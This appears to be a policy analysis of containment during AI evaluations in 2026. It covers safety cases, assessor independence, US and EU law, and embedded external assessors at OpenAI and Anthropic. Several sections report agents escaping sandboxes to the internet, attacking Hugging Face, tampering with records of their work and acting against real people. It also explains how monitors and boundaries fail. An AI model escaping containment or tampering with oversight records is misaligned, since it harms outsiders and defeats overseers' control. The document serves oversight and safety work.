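The pause came only after a public disaster and a warning about Astra, for which OpenAI's framework already required a pause. By then OpenAI's interests had also changed. It and Anthropic are both preparing to sell shares to the public, and a second break-in at another company could cost them far more than two weeks of training. This suggests that incentives for caution are strongest just after an accident and may fade as people forget it.

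Anthropic's security effort is better evidence, because it began in April, before the July incidents. About 150 product engineers moved to it, some researchers temporarily left model training to work on safeguards, and product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict exit criteria before returning to its usual work, and most had done so by early summer.

The exit criteria cleverly allowed the engineers to return to their old managers only when the security work met the standard, so every manager who wanted staff back had a reason to help finish it. If the return date had been fixed, the managers could have just waited.

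But incentives may also explain why the effort overlooked evaluations. Anthropic seems to have been protecting what it would be hurt most directly by losing, such as its models and its customers' data. A sandbox full of fictional companies was easy to leave out. A developer can spend heavily on safety and still neglect risks that fall mainly on other people.

Some of the pressure is also beyond any one company's control. Ajeya Cotra, one of the outside investigators, said in Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* that the industry needs agreed rules, enforced uniformly and fairly. She called focusing only on securing test environments a "losing battle", because the more capable models of six months from now will look harder for holes. Anthropic has likewise asked for an externally verifiable way to coordinate the pace of development.

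### Which remedies are worth trying?

A separate budget for containment is the simplest remedy. The company should pay for monitoring and sandbox checks centrally, and a team that uses less of either should not get more runs in exchange. NASA follows a similar principle by funding its technical authorities separately from the programmes they check. The main danger is that a central budget is easy to cut when money is short. To guard against this, the company could set the budget at a fixed share of all evaluation computing, so that it grows with testing.

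Staff should also get credit for stopping a run, even if the alarm turns out to be false. If a company praises only those who were right, others will wait until they are sure. But praising every stop would lead some people to stop runs to look diligent. It makes more sense to review a sample of decisions, including decisions to let a run continue, and judge each on what the person knew at the time.

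Managers should be wary of counting incidents. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* (1996), Amy Edmondson found that hospital units with better-rated leadership recorded more drug errors, apparently because their nurses were more willing to report them. Similarly, an evaluation team that reports no anomalies for a year may have an excellent sandbox or staff who are afraid to report problems. If a manager earns a bonus for low numbers, fear among staff is probably the reason for them.

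Dissent needs protection for the same reason. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz writes that OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved with the METR report on Hugging Face, ostensibly for sharing information inappropriately with outside collaborators. He leaves open whether the dismissals were justified, but thinks they could discourage others from speaking up. This is one commentator's account, and companies have a right to protect their secrets. But employees will struggle to tell a firing for a leak from a firing for dissent unless the company has told them in advance what they may share and with whom. Someone outside the employee's chain of command should review any dismissal that follows a safety objection.

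Google's *Site Reliability Engineering* recommends blameless reviews, in which investigators assume that people acted reasonably on what they knew and look for what misled them. In a related arrangement, NASA has collected confidential safety reports for the US aviation regulator since 1976, and a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation can usually avoid a penalty. Evaluation teams could similarly protect people who promptly report their mistakes, but not people who hide a mistake or break a rule on purpose.

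A blameless review should still be specific. OpenAI's published accounts of July name no individual responders, which is fair to them, but they also leave out why the on-call staff thought the June run could continue and what pressure they were under. A review could keep the names private and still record whether those staff feared delaying an important result, or whether anyone had ever been thanked for stopping a run.

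## Can a safety case show that an evaluation is safe to run?

The people who want a test to go ahead are usually the ones who explain why it is safe. A safety case requires them to write that explanation as a series of claims that someone else can challenge. How much it shows depends on how seriously anyone challenges those claims. OpenAI had a safety case for the training run in which a model reached the internet on 20 September, but the safety case made a false claim about the sandbox.

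### How a safety case works

A safety case starts with a claim, such as "this sandbox cannot reach the internet". The writer breaks a large claim into smaller ones, gives evidence for each, and argues that together they prove the large one. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, uses a standard definition in which a safety case must show that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". A case for testing one model in one sandbox therefore doesn't show that it is safe to test a stronger model in the same sandbox.

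A defeater is a reason the argument might fail. Suppose the argument is that the sandbox can contain a model because a probe tried to connect to the internet and couldn't. If a model got out of the same sandbox yesterday, the claim is false. If the probe was broken, it would have failed to connect anyway. If the probe worked but tested only one of six machines, the result doesn't cover the other five. The writer should list defeaters like these and answer each one, or admit that some doubt remains.

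The safety case comes largely from British industry. Britain began to license nuclear sites after a reactor fire at Windscale in 1957, and operators had to justify the safety of their plants in writing. In 1988 an explosion and fire on Piper Alpha, a North Sea oil platform, killed 167 people. Lord Cullen's public inquiry recommended that every offshore operator submit a safety case to the regulator, and this became law in 1992. Britain's air traffic services and armed forces also adopted the method. The operator makes the argument for safety because it knows its equipment best, and the regulator looks for flaws in that argument.

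### A case for one hacking test

Suppose a developer wants to run a hacking test 2,000 times on one model with its safeguards off. The model will attack a simulated company network of 20 machines and should have no internet access. The safety case's top claim is that these runs will not affect any system outside the declared scope of the 20 machines and a short list of supporting services. The table sets out four smaller claims that could support it.

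| Sub-claim | Acceptable evidence | Defeater | Who writes it | Who challenges it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The boundary holds against this model | Failed escape attempts by this model, or a stronger one, from a copy of the finished sandbox | The model tries more things in a 20-hour run than in a short practice | Infrastructure engineer | A security engineer from another team |
| Staff would see a breach in time | Staged violations, with the time from each violation to the alert | The fault that opens the boundary also blinds the monitor | On-call security team | A monitoring specialist from another team |
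| Someone can and will stop the run | An unannounced drill at night, with the time until the model stopped | Staff wait for an automatic stop or for a manager's permission | The evaluation's owner | The responders who will be on duty |
| The case lapses when the model or configuration changes | A demonstration that the system refuses to start a run with altered settings | Something outside the settings changes, such as a newly discovered software flaw | Operator | A colleague who tries to start an altered run |

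The evaluation's owner assembles the safety case, and the safety reviewer accepts or refuses it. Other people should raise most of the objections, because a reviewer who has raised one is no longer neutral about the answer to it. Much of the evidence will come from the checks a team should make before any dangerous run.

The boundary claim is the hardest to support. The team would need around 600,000 failed escape attempts to show by testing alone that the expected number of escapes in 2,000 runs is below 0.01. So the team also has to argue from how the sandbox works, for instance that it has no physical connection to the internet.

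Attack tests are more convincing if they have found something before. *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October, describes how OpenAI used its strongest models to attack its own containment. The findings included escapes from hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and communication between tasks that should have been isolated. These findings show that the attackers could find real faults. If the same attackers fail after the repairs, that is stronger evidence that the containment works than a failure by a team that has never found anything.

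The second claim has to define "in time" as a number. If an alert can take 30 minutes, a decision another 30 and the shutdown 10, the team needs 70 minutes. If the model could plausibly damage a real company within 45 minutes, the claim is false even when everything works as designed.

A policy is weak evidence for the third claim. OpenAI's 30-minute rule specifies when staff should pause a run, but only a drill or a real emergency can show that they will.

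Writing the case also shows that the top claim may be too strict. On 20 September the model affected an outside system as soon as it sent its first question to a public chatbot, so even an instant shutdown would not have made the claim true. Detection and stopping can limit the damage from a breach but can't undo it. The team could keep the claim and rely entirely on the boundary, or replace it with one that all the protections support, such as a chance of serious harm to outsiders below one in 200.

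Suppose there is a 2% chance that the boundary fails at some point in the evaluation, the monitor misses 10% of breaches, and staff fail to stop 10% of those it catches. The chance of an uncontrolled breach is then 2% × (10% + 90% × 10%), or about 0.4%, which meets the target. But if half of all boundary failures also blind the monitor, it misses 55% of breaches and the chance rises to about 1.2%. The risk is three times as high, even though the evidence for each sub-claim, taken separately, is the same. A challenger should therefore examine how the sub-claims depend on one another as well as the sub-claims themselves. A real team would know these numbers only roughly.

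### How independent should the assessor be?

IEC 61508, an international standard for safety equipment that relies on electronics and software, sets three grades of independence for assessors. An independent person has no direct responsibility for the work under assessment and took no part in it. An independent department is separate from the departments that did the work. An independent organisation also has separate management and resources. In the 2010 edition, the minimum grade rises with the harm a failure could cause.

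| Possible harm | Minimum assessor |
|---|---|
| Minor, temporary injury | Independent person |
| Serious permanent injury, or one death | Independent person, or a department if the work is unfamiliar, complex or new |
| Several deaths | Independent department, or an organisation if the work is unfamiliar, complex or new |
| Very many deaths | Independent organisation |

A similar scale applies to the design of the equipment, with stricter grades for safety functions that have to be more reliable.

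The scale is a reasonable starting point for AI developers, although it covers injuries and so gives no guidance on stolen data. An independent person could assess a written chemistry quiz. A hacking test with the safeguards off is harder to place, but a capable model that escaped could conceivably disable a hospital's computers and cause several deaths. Since the technology is also new and complex, by the standard's logic an independent organisation would assess the test.

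Bringing in an outside organisation for every test would be slow. The organisation could instead assess the sandbox and operating rules once for each new model, and an independent department could check that each evaluation stays within them. OpenAI has begun to admit embedded assessors and describes their work as "complementing our safety cases" (quoted by Mowshowitz).

Under IEC 61508, a company can sometimes use its own staff as the independent organisation if they have separate management and resources. This would be hard to justify at OpenAI, where safety and research answer to the same vice president, though a safety team there might count as a separate department.

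### From proposals to OpenAI's guidelines

Early proposals for AI safety cases were mainly about training and release. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers should be able to explain why their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy, and its definition of development covered designing, training, fine-tuning and adding safeguards, but not testing. Anthropic sketched possible arguments the same year and thought a mathematical guarantee of an AI system's safety was probably infeasible. It hoped for a clear argument that put an upper bound on the probability of catastrophe from training or deploying a model, and warned that a full case could easily run to hundreds of pages.

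Later work has focused more on who can check the argument. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) proposed fuller safety documentation for AI developers, based on the rules for nuclear energy, aviation software, cybersecurity and healthcare. They argued that secrecy about testing makes it hard to verify a company's claims or hold the company liable for harm. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* draws on older safety-critical industries, where engineers maintain a safety case throughout a system's life and assess how much confidence each part deserves.

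OpenAI wrote in its guidelines of 28 September 2026 that the safety documentation for each frontier training run would ideally amount to a full safety case. It calls safety cases an "aspirational north star" because each new level of capability brings complexities that make it hard to match the rigour of aviation or nuclear power.

The technical part calls for evidence about alignment training, containment and monitoring. Staff should find and fix tasks that reward cheating, and track whether a model recognises that it is being tested, with thresholds that block further work. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, OpenAI also wants attack tests on every service the model could interact with during training. Saved versions of the models now in training should carry out the attacks, but only after someone has analysed whether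 the attack test itself is safe. The guidelines also include the automatic pause for unanswered alerts.

*OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes OpenAI's process for reviewing a safety case. Someone other than the case's author writes a "dissent report" that looks for flaws in the case and gives an independent estimate of the risk. The training team must respond before the case goes to the senior research and safety managers, each of whom can veto the run. The board's Safety and Security Committee should be able to see the case, and auditors need enough access to check whether it is true. OpenAI also wants a plan ready for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, undermines the case.

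IT之家 mentions another useful requirement, that staff should easily be able to find everywhere a misaligned model's output has gone, such as training data or the grading of other models. OpenAI had trouble even finding every running copy of its research model in July.

After a serious incident, OpenAI wants researchers to work out how training produced the behaviour and to test their explanation with experiments. Employees should get regular updates and be able to request the original transcripts. The company should warn affected outsiders as soon as possible and publish its findings once the investigation ends.

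In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, Zvi Mowshowitz called the list "miles ahead" of existing practice but wanted an attempt to count as an incident even if something blocks it or the model gives up. OpenAI's own history supports him, because a team that counted only successes would have missed the earliest warning. According to OpenAI's technical report, an agent tried and failed to get internet access on 8 May while working on a task that OpenAI had accidentally made impossible. Other agents succeeded less than three weeks later.

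### Do the guidelines cover evaluations?

OpenAI wrote the guidelines for reinforcement learning, and The Indian Express notes that they do not cover a model's internal use or release. They mention evaluations only in places, such as where OpenAI wants tamper-proof records of agents' activity in both evaluations and training. On a strict reading of the guidelines, a team could have started another evaluation like ExploitGym in October without a safety case.

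The later rules for Control Room, OpenAI's job-tracking system, go further and require a safety case for every job in which a model acts as an agent, including evaluations. OpenAI's November account of its risk management also lists safety cases among the processes the company has introduced. But it is unclear whether the safety case for an evaluation needs a dissent report, or whether the senior managers who can veto a training run must also approve it.

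Reviewers probably could not read a separate safety case for every evaluation job. If a company starts 200 jobs a week and each case takes two hours to read properly, reviewing the cases would occupy ten people full time. The obvious solution is to let similar jobs share a case. This is sensible if the jobs really are similar, but it also makes it easy for an engineer to link a new test to an old case without reading either closely.

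### The aircraft that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, a British military Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan shortly after refuelling in the air. All 14 people on board died. Fuel had probably reached a hot pipe, a danger that had been present in the design for decades. The aircraft had a recent safety case, which should have identified this danger.

Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official review, described the Nimrod safety case in his 2009 report as "a lamentable job from start to finish". BAE Systems, which did most of the work, had left about 40% of the hazards open and 30% unclassified, and had not made this clear to its customer, the Ministry of Defence. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, signed off the work without reading BAE's reports. Haddon-Cave found a widespread assumption that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully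 for 30 years, so the people involved treated the safety case as paperwork to confirm that it was safe.

QinetiQ was a separate company, so independence on paper achieved nothing here. An assessor has to do some work before the independence matters.

The value of an approved safety case depends on how often unsafe runs also get approved, which might not be apparent from how thorough the case looks. Suppose that 10% of proposed runs are unsafe and that reviewers approve 95% of the safe ones. If they also approve 80% of the unsafe ones, an approved run still has an 8.6% chance of being unsafe, only slightly below the original 10%. If tougher challenges to the cases cut that 80% to 20%, the chance falls to 2.3%.

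AI developers can make the same mistake. Even after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's technical report included a passage under the heading that evaluations like ExploitGym "were conducted in a secure environment". The passage then accurately describes what the environment was designed to do. But an engineer who starts from that heading will look for, and find, plenty of evidence that the environment is secure.

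Haddon-Cave wanted the armed forces to keep safety cases but call them "risk cases", make them short and easy to understand, and give the people who use the equipment a larger part in writing them. This advice suits evaluations well, particularly on length, because someone responding to an incident at night can't work through hundreds of pages.

### Does arguing for safety make people overlook danger?

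Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, raised a more basic objection in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People who set out to argue that a system is safe tend to notice evidence that it is and explain away evidence that it isn't. This confirmation bias affects even honest, competent engineers. She would rather they try to show that the system is unsafe, starting early in the design. She also pointed out that there was little evidence on whether safety cases work.

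The question an engineer starts with affects what they check. An engineer who has to show that a sandbox is sealed might run a connection test and write down the result, while one who has to explain how the model could end up inside a real company would probably begin by listing every service the sandbox shares with something else. In OpenAI's case, that list would have included the package service that agents misused in July.

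Defenders of safety cases reply that the method already covers this second question through defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim. Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University developed the idea in *Eliminative Argumentation* (2015), where confidence in a claim grows as the writer rules out these doubts. On this view, a hundred successful connection tests add little confidence if they all leave the same doubt unresolved. OpenAI's dissent report has a similar purpose, but someone who did not write the argument looks for its faults.

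This answers much, but not all, of Leveson's objection. It is unclear from press accounts whether the dissenter comes from the same team, and a colleague with the same deadline will probably be gentler than someone from another team. Dissent reports can also become a formality, listing a few mild concerns and then recommending that the run proceed. A company could check for this by counting how often a report changes a run. If 50 reports in a row change nothing, either the runs are unusually good or the dissenters aren't trying.

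A team could also keep the safety case and follow Leveson's advice. It would list the ways a run could hurt outsiders before arguing that it won't, and give the list to the challenger. If the team has time to write only the list or the safety case, the list is probably more useful.

### Does anyone know how to write one for AI?

Some critics think AI is a bad subject for safety cases, however carefully people write them. MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about advanced AI, argues in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* that any list of worrying scenarios will be incomplete "in potentially fatal ways", because advanced AI may do things nobody could have expected. MIRI is right that no challenger can write down a defeater they haven't thought of. The best protection is to include some claims that don't depend on predicting how a failure will happen. For example,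 a monitor that detects any traffic leaving the sandbox can catch an escape through a flaw nobody knew existed.

Long (2026), in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, writes that safety engineers usually simplify their work by considering a system only under stated operating conditions and by concentrating on its intended use rather than on attacks. He doubts that their methods transfer easily to highly capable AI, because applying them immediately raises unsolved scientific questions.

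The first simplification fits an evaluation unusually well, since the testers build the whole environment and decide how long the run lasts. The second fits badly because the intended use of a hacking test is an attack, so the sandbox has to contain a model that behaves like an intruder.

Westover (2026), in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, argues against letting companies release models whenever auditors accept a safety case. He writes that nobody knows, even in theory, how to argue convincingly that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. He concludes that companies under strong pressure to continue would keep taking risks, "but now with a stamp of approval".

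That is a strong objection to using safety cases for release. It is weaker for a single evaluation, where the team only has to show that this sandbox will hold this model for a few days, with people watching, rather than that the model is safe. The team can also make that claim easier to support by removing connections or shortening the run. A developer can't do much of that for a product with millions of users. But the difficulty returns as models improve, because every claim about the sandbox is partly a guess about what the model can do.

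The pressure that worries Westover applies just as much to evaluations. There is also no agreed standard that a reviewer could cite when refusing a case with too little evidence, so for now each developer decides for itself how much is enough. AISI's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) says that progress in AI has outpaced several practices for managing risk, especially now that dangers appear during development. AISI hopes to help establish best practice that could later inform formal standards, but it does not intend to impose requirements.

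### Which failures of 2026 would a safety case have exposed?

AISI's July test is the easiest to judge. Its agents had open internet access, so AISI could not have claimed in a safety case that the boundary kept them away from real people. It would have had to justify the connection and explain what would stop an agent from misusing it. That explanation would have failed too, because AISI had no monitoring built for the evaluation. AISI might have gone ahead anyway, but somebody would have had to accept both gaps in writing.

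In the case of Anthropic and Irregular, whether a reviewer would have caught the fault depends on what they accepted as evidence. A live connection test would have exposed it, but a signed statement from the contractor would only have repeated the error.

A safety case for OpenAI's ExploitGym runs would have revealed some of the problems. The owner would have found no good evidence that staff would see a breach in time, since the company wasn't applying its reasoning monitor to these tests. On 7 July a reviewer could have asked why a case that had just failed was valid again after two days of repairs. The case would probably not have revealed the previously unknown software flaws, and it could have included what one team saw in May only if that team had told the person writing it.

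Some failures happen after everyone relevant knows the facts. Months before the July attack, two OpenAI employees warned executives by email that new models lacked proper monitoring during testing, according to a New York Times report that DT Next republished as *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn't Doing Enough About Security*. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible so that the models could be released on time. OpenAI says it takes such reports seriously. The employees are anonymous, and it isn't clear which tests they meant, but their account fits poorly with OpenAI's explanation that it had judged other work to be riskier.

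A written safety case would not have supplied what was missing there, but it might have changed the conversation a little, because an executive would have had to approve a case with an obvious gap instead of replying to an email. David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before he resigned, blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, according to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits*. He wants AI developers to copy the redundancy of nuclear plants and busy airports, where one person's error doesn't lead to disaster.

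Of these incidents, only the escape on 20 September has a published account that describes a safety case already in use. The safety case's claim about monitoring held when its claim about the sandbox failed, so the two-layer argument did better than one based on the sandbox alone would have. But the run was slow to stop, so the case also needed a claim that someone would stop it, and a drill the week before to test that claim.

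## Can anyone outside the company inspect or block an evaluation?

Outsiders can see more of a developer's tests than they could a year ago, but none of the main laws or agreements of 2026 clearly lets them block a test. Governments have some power to keep a model off the market, but that does not stop a company from testing it internally. Outside assessors can read internal records and publish part of what they find, mostly on terms the company sets.

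The powers to see results, publish them and block a run are easy to confuse. An outsider who can see the results of a network test may notice that a sandbox has an open connection. If they can also publish the results, they can embarrass the company into closing it. But only someone who can block the run can keep the model out of the sandbox until the connection is closed.

### European law mostly begins at the market

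Article 55 of the EU's AI Act covers general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable ones. Their providers must test them, including by attacking them, reduce serious risks, keep the models secure and report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. The duty to reduce risks includes those that come from developing a model, so it could in principle cover a dangerous evaluation.

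But the Act applies to models that a company places on the European market, and Article 2 exempts research, testing and development before that happens. The two provisions are consistent if a company must account for how it developed a model only once it sells that model. On that reading, the Act would not cover models that never go on sale, like the research prototype that was mainly responsible for the Hugging Face intrusion and that OpenAI did not intend to release.

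The gap may be narrower than it looks. The Act's introductory text exempts a company's own model if the company uses it purely for internal processes that are not essential to a product or service for others, and if nobody's rights are affected. A regulator could argue that a model is essential to a commercial product if it writes the product's code, or that a break-in affects people's rights. The first argument would be hard to make about a prototype that had only been tested.

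Companies can follow the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed the code. Under it, a company assigns responsibility for overseeing systemic risk, managing it, supporting and monitoring that work, and assuring the board that the work is adequate. The manager who is responsible for a hacking test would therefore have a different job from the person who reports on it to the board. This separates duties, but the code does not let the person providing assurance veto a test, and it requires outside assurance only "as appropriate".

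The code requires a company to have outside evaluators test its model, unless the company can show that the model is about as safe as one already assessed or cannot find suitable evaluators. Signatories must also make a first report of a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model within five days.

The Commission can demand documents, evaluate a model itself and order a company to restrict or withdraw it, although a company cannot withdraw a model it never sold. The Commission can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, which might include changing how it tests. Such an order would follow an investigation, so it would probably come too late to affect most evaluations, which finish within days.

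### What the states ask for

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers internal models more directly. Most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million that train very large models. They must publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they use outside assessors and how they manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally. They must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of those risks, normally every three months.

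California officials can therefore learn something about models the public has never heard of. But the company writes the summary, and SB 53 gives officials no power to inspect the sandbox or block a test. The law's definition of deployment also excludes giving a model to a third party mainly for evaluation, so a developer that sends a model to a contractor such as Irregular with the safeguards off avoids the duties that come with a release.

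Developers must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. A loss of control counts if it causes death or injury, and the Hugging Face attack caused no reported deaths or injuries. Deceiving the developer to get around controls can also count, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to elicit it. Lawyers could argue either way about whether the July incident qualifies. ExploitGym was designed to elicit hacking, and the agents also tried to tamper with the records of their own work, but Wijk and colleagues found that the agents only rarely seemed motivated to deceive people.

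SB 53 requires a large developer to follow its own published framework or face penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which may be the law's most useful provision for evaluations. If a company's framework required an independent reviewer's approval before any hacking test, California could probably penalise the company for starting one without it. No major developer's framework clearly contains such a rule, so California has none to enforce yet.

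SB 53 also protects employees with safety duties who report grave dangers. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about unmonitored tests. Someone in their position could go to the attorney general if the danger were serious enough to meet the law's definition.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar in most respects but gives developers only 72 hours to report a safety incident. The version that legislators passed in 2025 would have banned the deployment of models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The final law dropped this ban, which applied to deployment and would not have stopped a test.

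Illinois will require annual audits from 2028. An audit could show that a company habitually starts dangerous tests without approval, but it might come months after a test has caused harm.

### What can Washington block?

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that the accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. In a post quoted by ITPro, OpenAI said it had agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls". An auditor could tell the board committee that nobody checks the sandboxes, but nobody can sue the company under the accord for ignoring the warning.

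A June 2026 critique of a proposed federal test objected that its evaluator could not block a release. This is a fair complaint about release, but the power to block one would not have made the test itself safer, because the release decision comes after testing.

The US government can restrict a model quickly. In June it imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 over national security concerns, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*. Anthropic had to suspend access to both models, and the government lifted the restrictions by the end of the month. The restrictions are not known to have limited Anthropic's own tests. Within a few weeks, Mythos 5 was acting against real people from a British government sandbox.

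| | Who may see | What the company must publish | Who may block | Does it cover a model that never leaves the company? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and code | The Commission, and usually outside evaluators | Summaries, where necessary | The Commission, for models on the market | Probably not |
| California's SB 53 | State officials, through summaries and incident reports | Its safety framework | Nobody | Partly, through its rules on internal use |
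| New York's RAISE Act | State officials, through incident reports | Its safety framework | Nobody | Partly, as in California |
| White House Accord | An outside auditor | Nothing it can be forced to | Nobody | As far as the company allows |

### What investigators saw at OpenAI

Companies used to control most of what outside testers could tell the public. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, that it reported outside testers' findings in its own publications "where possible and relevant". When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it could read the model's raw reasoning, but OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the post about the results.

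Outsiders who investigated the Hugging Face attack had more freedom to publish but very little time. OpenAI invited two people from METR and one from Redwood Research for two days. It invited them back twice, partly because they had pointed out gaps in the data, and they spent six days on site in total. They received about 1,300 transcripts, all extremely long. If the three had divided them equally, each would have had to read about 72 a day.

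The investigators relied heavily on AI agents to do the reading. Redwood researcher Ryan Greenblatt wrote afterwards that the agents' analyses were often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The investigators said much the same about their methods in their report.

OpenAI had the right to redact the report and allowed only 30 verbatim extracts from the models' reasoning, while the investigators' private version had more than 100. But Wijk and colleagues could describe the terms of their work and tell readers whether anything important was missing. They wrote that, apart from what they had noted in the text, OpenAI had removed nothing that mattered to their conclusions. This arrangement protects trade secrets without letting the company conceal that it has withheld something.

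The scope of the investigation limited it more than the redactions did. It covered how the agents behaved, mostly between 7 and 13 July, but not the message boards of May, the effectiveness of OpenAI's safeguards, or the quality of OpenAI's own investigation and repairs. The outsiders' job therefore did not include finding out who approved the restart on 7 July or why the responders had let a run continue in June. Those are the most important questions for understanding who can stop a test, and the public still has only OpenAI's account of them.

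### Anthropic's terms for METR

METR got much wider terms for investigating Anthropic's four incidents. The agreement runs for eight weeks, the two sides can extend it, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as it needs. METR can read transcripts from outside the incident period, and Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with it. Abdullahi (2026) reported in *Anthropic Grants AI Safety Evaluator METR Employee-Level System Access* that by mid-October Anthropic had given METR employee-level access to its internal systems for safety reviews.

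METR does not appear to have published its findings on the incidents yet. Its separate report of 5 November, on how Anthropic uses AI to speed up its research, suggests some of what wide access can produce. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR spent 11 weeks on the report, interviewed employees and drew on informal polls in the company's internal chat. It also told the public about several unreleased models, including the months in which Anthropic had finished training them, which an outside tester with access only to released products could not have done.

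### OpenAI's embedded assessors

An embedded assessor is an outside evaluator who works inside a developer, with access to its internal models, data and staff. The idea became popular after July because outside evaluators have traditionally tested a finished model shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) correctly argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development. A model that the developer never plans to release may not get an outside test.

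On 16 November OpenAI named its first four embedded assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. They have different jobs:

- Apollo Research will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice.
- METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. A broader study of the company's monitoring still depends on agreeing its scope.
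- Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests.
- Goodfire will study what happens inside models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers.

Goodfire's role looks least like an inspection. Mowshowitz thinks it resembles contract work for OpenAI, although Goodfire will publish some of what it learns.

Apollo and Transluce have published their terms in some detail. Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months with "scoped rules of access", according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). OpenAI selects the employees they may talk to, though Apollo can suggest names. OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, but has agreed not to withhold it merely because it is unflattering, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*,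 which cites TechCrunch.

Transluce's six-week pilot with OpenAI begins in early December. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, its staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that exists only inside OpenAI, along with selected alignment tests, many old transcripts and safety case documents. OpenAI approves the people Transluce sends and decides on any request for more access. Transluce takes no payment, and OpenAI covers the computing costs.

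| Investigation | Time | What the outsiders may see | An important limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood, on the Hugging Face attack | Six days on site | The agents' messages and about 1,300 transcripts | OpenAI's safeguards and response were out of scope |
| METR, on Anthropic's incidents | Eight weeks, extendable | A wide range of transcripts, and staff who may share secrets | Any extension needs both sides' agreement |
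| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Four months | Agreed models, training records and approved staff | It cannot publish what employees say unless OpenAI confirms it or other evidence does |
| Transluce, at OpenAI | Six weeks | A few models, selected tests and safety case documents | It cannot publish results about internal-only models |

Because of its publication limit, Transluce could not tell the public if it found that an unreleased model behaved alarmingly in tests. It could tell the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted findings.

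Both organisations can at least explain how the restrictions affected their work. Transluce will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If OpenAI will not confirm something an employee told Apollo, Apollo can report the refusal. Readers will trust a favourable conclusion less if they learn that OpenAI declined 15 of 20 requests than if they learn that it declined none.

### Is this what Sam Altman promised?

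On 12 September Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, pledged to match Anthropic's commitment to embedded evaluators and to give them "employee-like access" to internal systems. Many safety researchers think the November programme falls well short of this.

Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told NPR that the four assessors had very narrow scopes and no access to Slack, OpenAI's internal chat (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Only two seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee who is not on the approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation.

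Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers OpenAI recently fired, said that during his last week he saw outside assessors negotiating for small improvements in access. He asked colleagues why these talks were necessary after Altman's promise, and nobody had a good answer. Balesni may have reasons to criticise his former employer. Mother Jones made similar criticisms, and its parent organisation has sued OpenAI.

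OpenAI told NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships. Lama Ahmad, who leads the programme, said OpenAI was giving access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who are not on the list.

OpenAI has not kept Altman's promise so far. The clearest evidence is Transluce's own statement that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. Transluce agreed to the terms and has little reason to belittle its own project. The programme is still better than a few days of access after a disaster. Transluce and OpenAI plan a broader assessment in early 2027, when it would be fairer to judge the pledge again.

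The criticism about Slack matters because an assessor who sees only the documents they request has to know beforehand that there is something to ask about. Different staff at OpenAI noticed the agents' notes in May and in June, and an assessor who could search the company's messages might have connected the two warnings.

### Does seeing more let anyone stop a test?

Even complete employee-like access would not give an outside assessor a veto. OpenAI's own on-call staff had that access on 27 June, and the run continued. None of the published terms lets an embedded assessor stop a run or refuse permission for one. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such evaluations "may not amount to much" if the findings have little influence on decisions.

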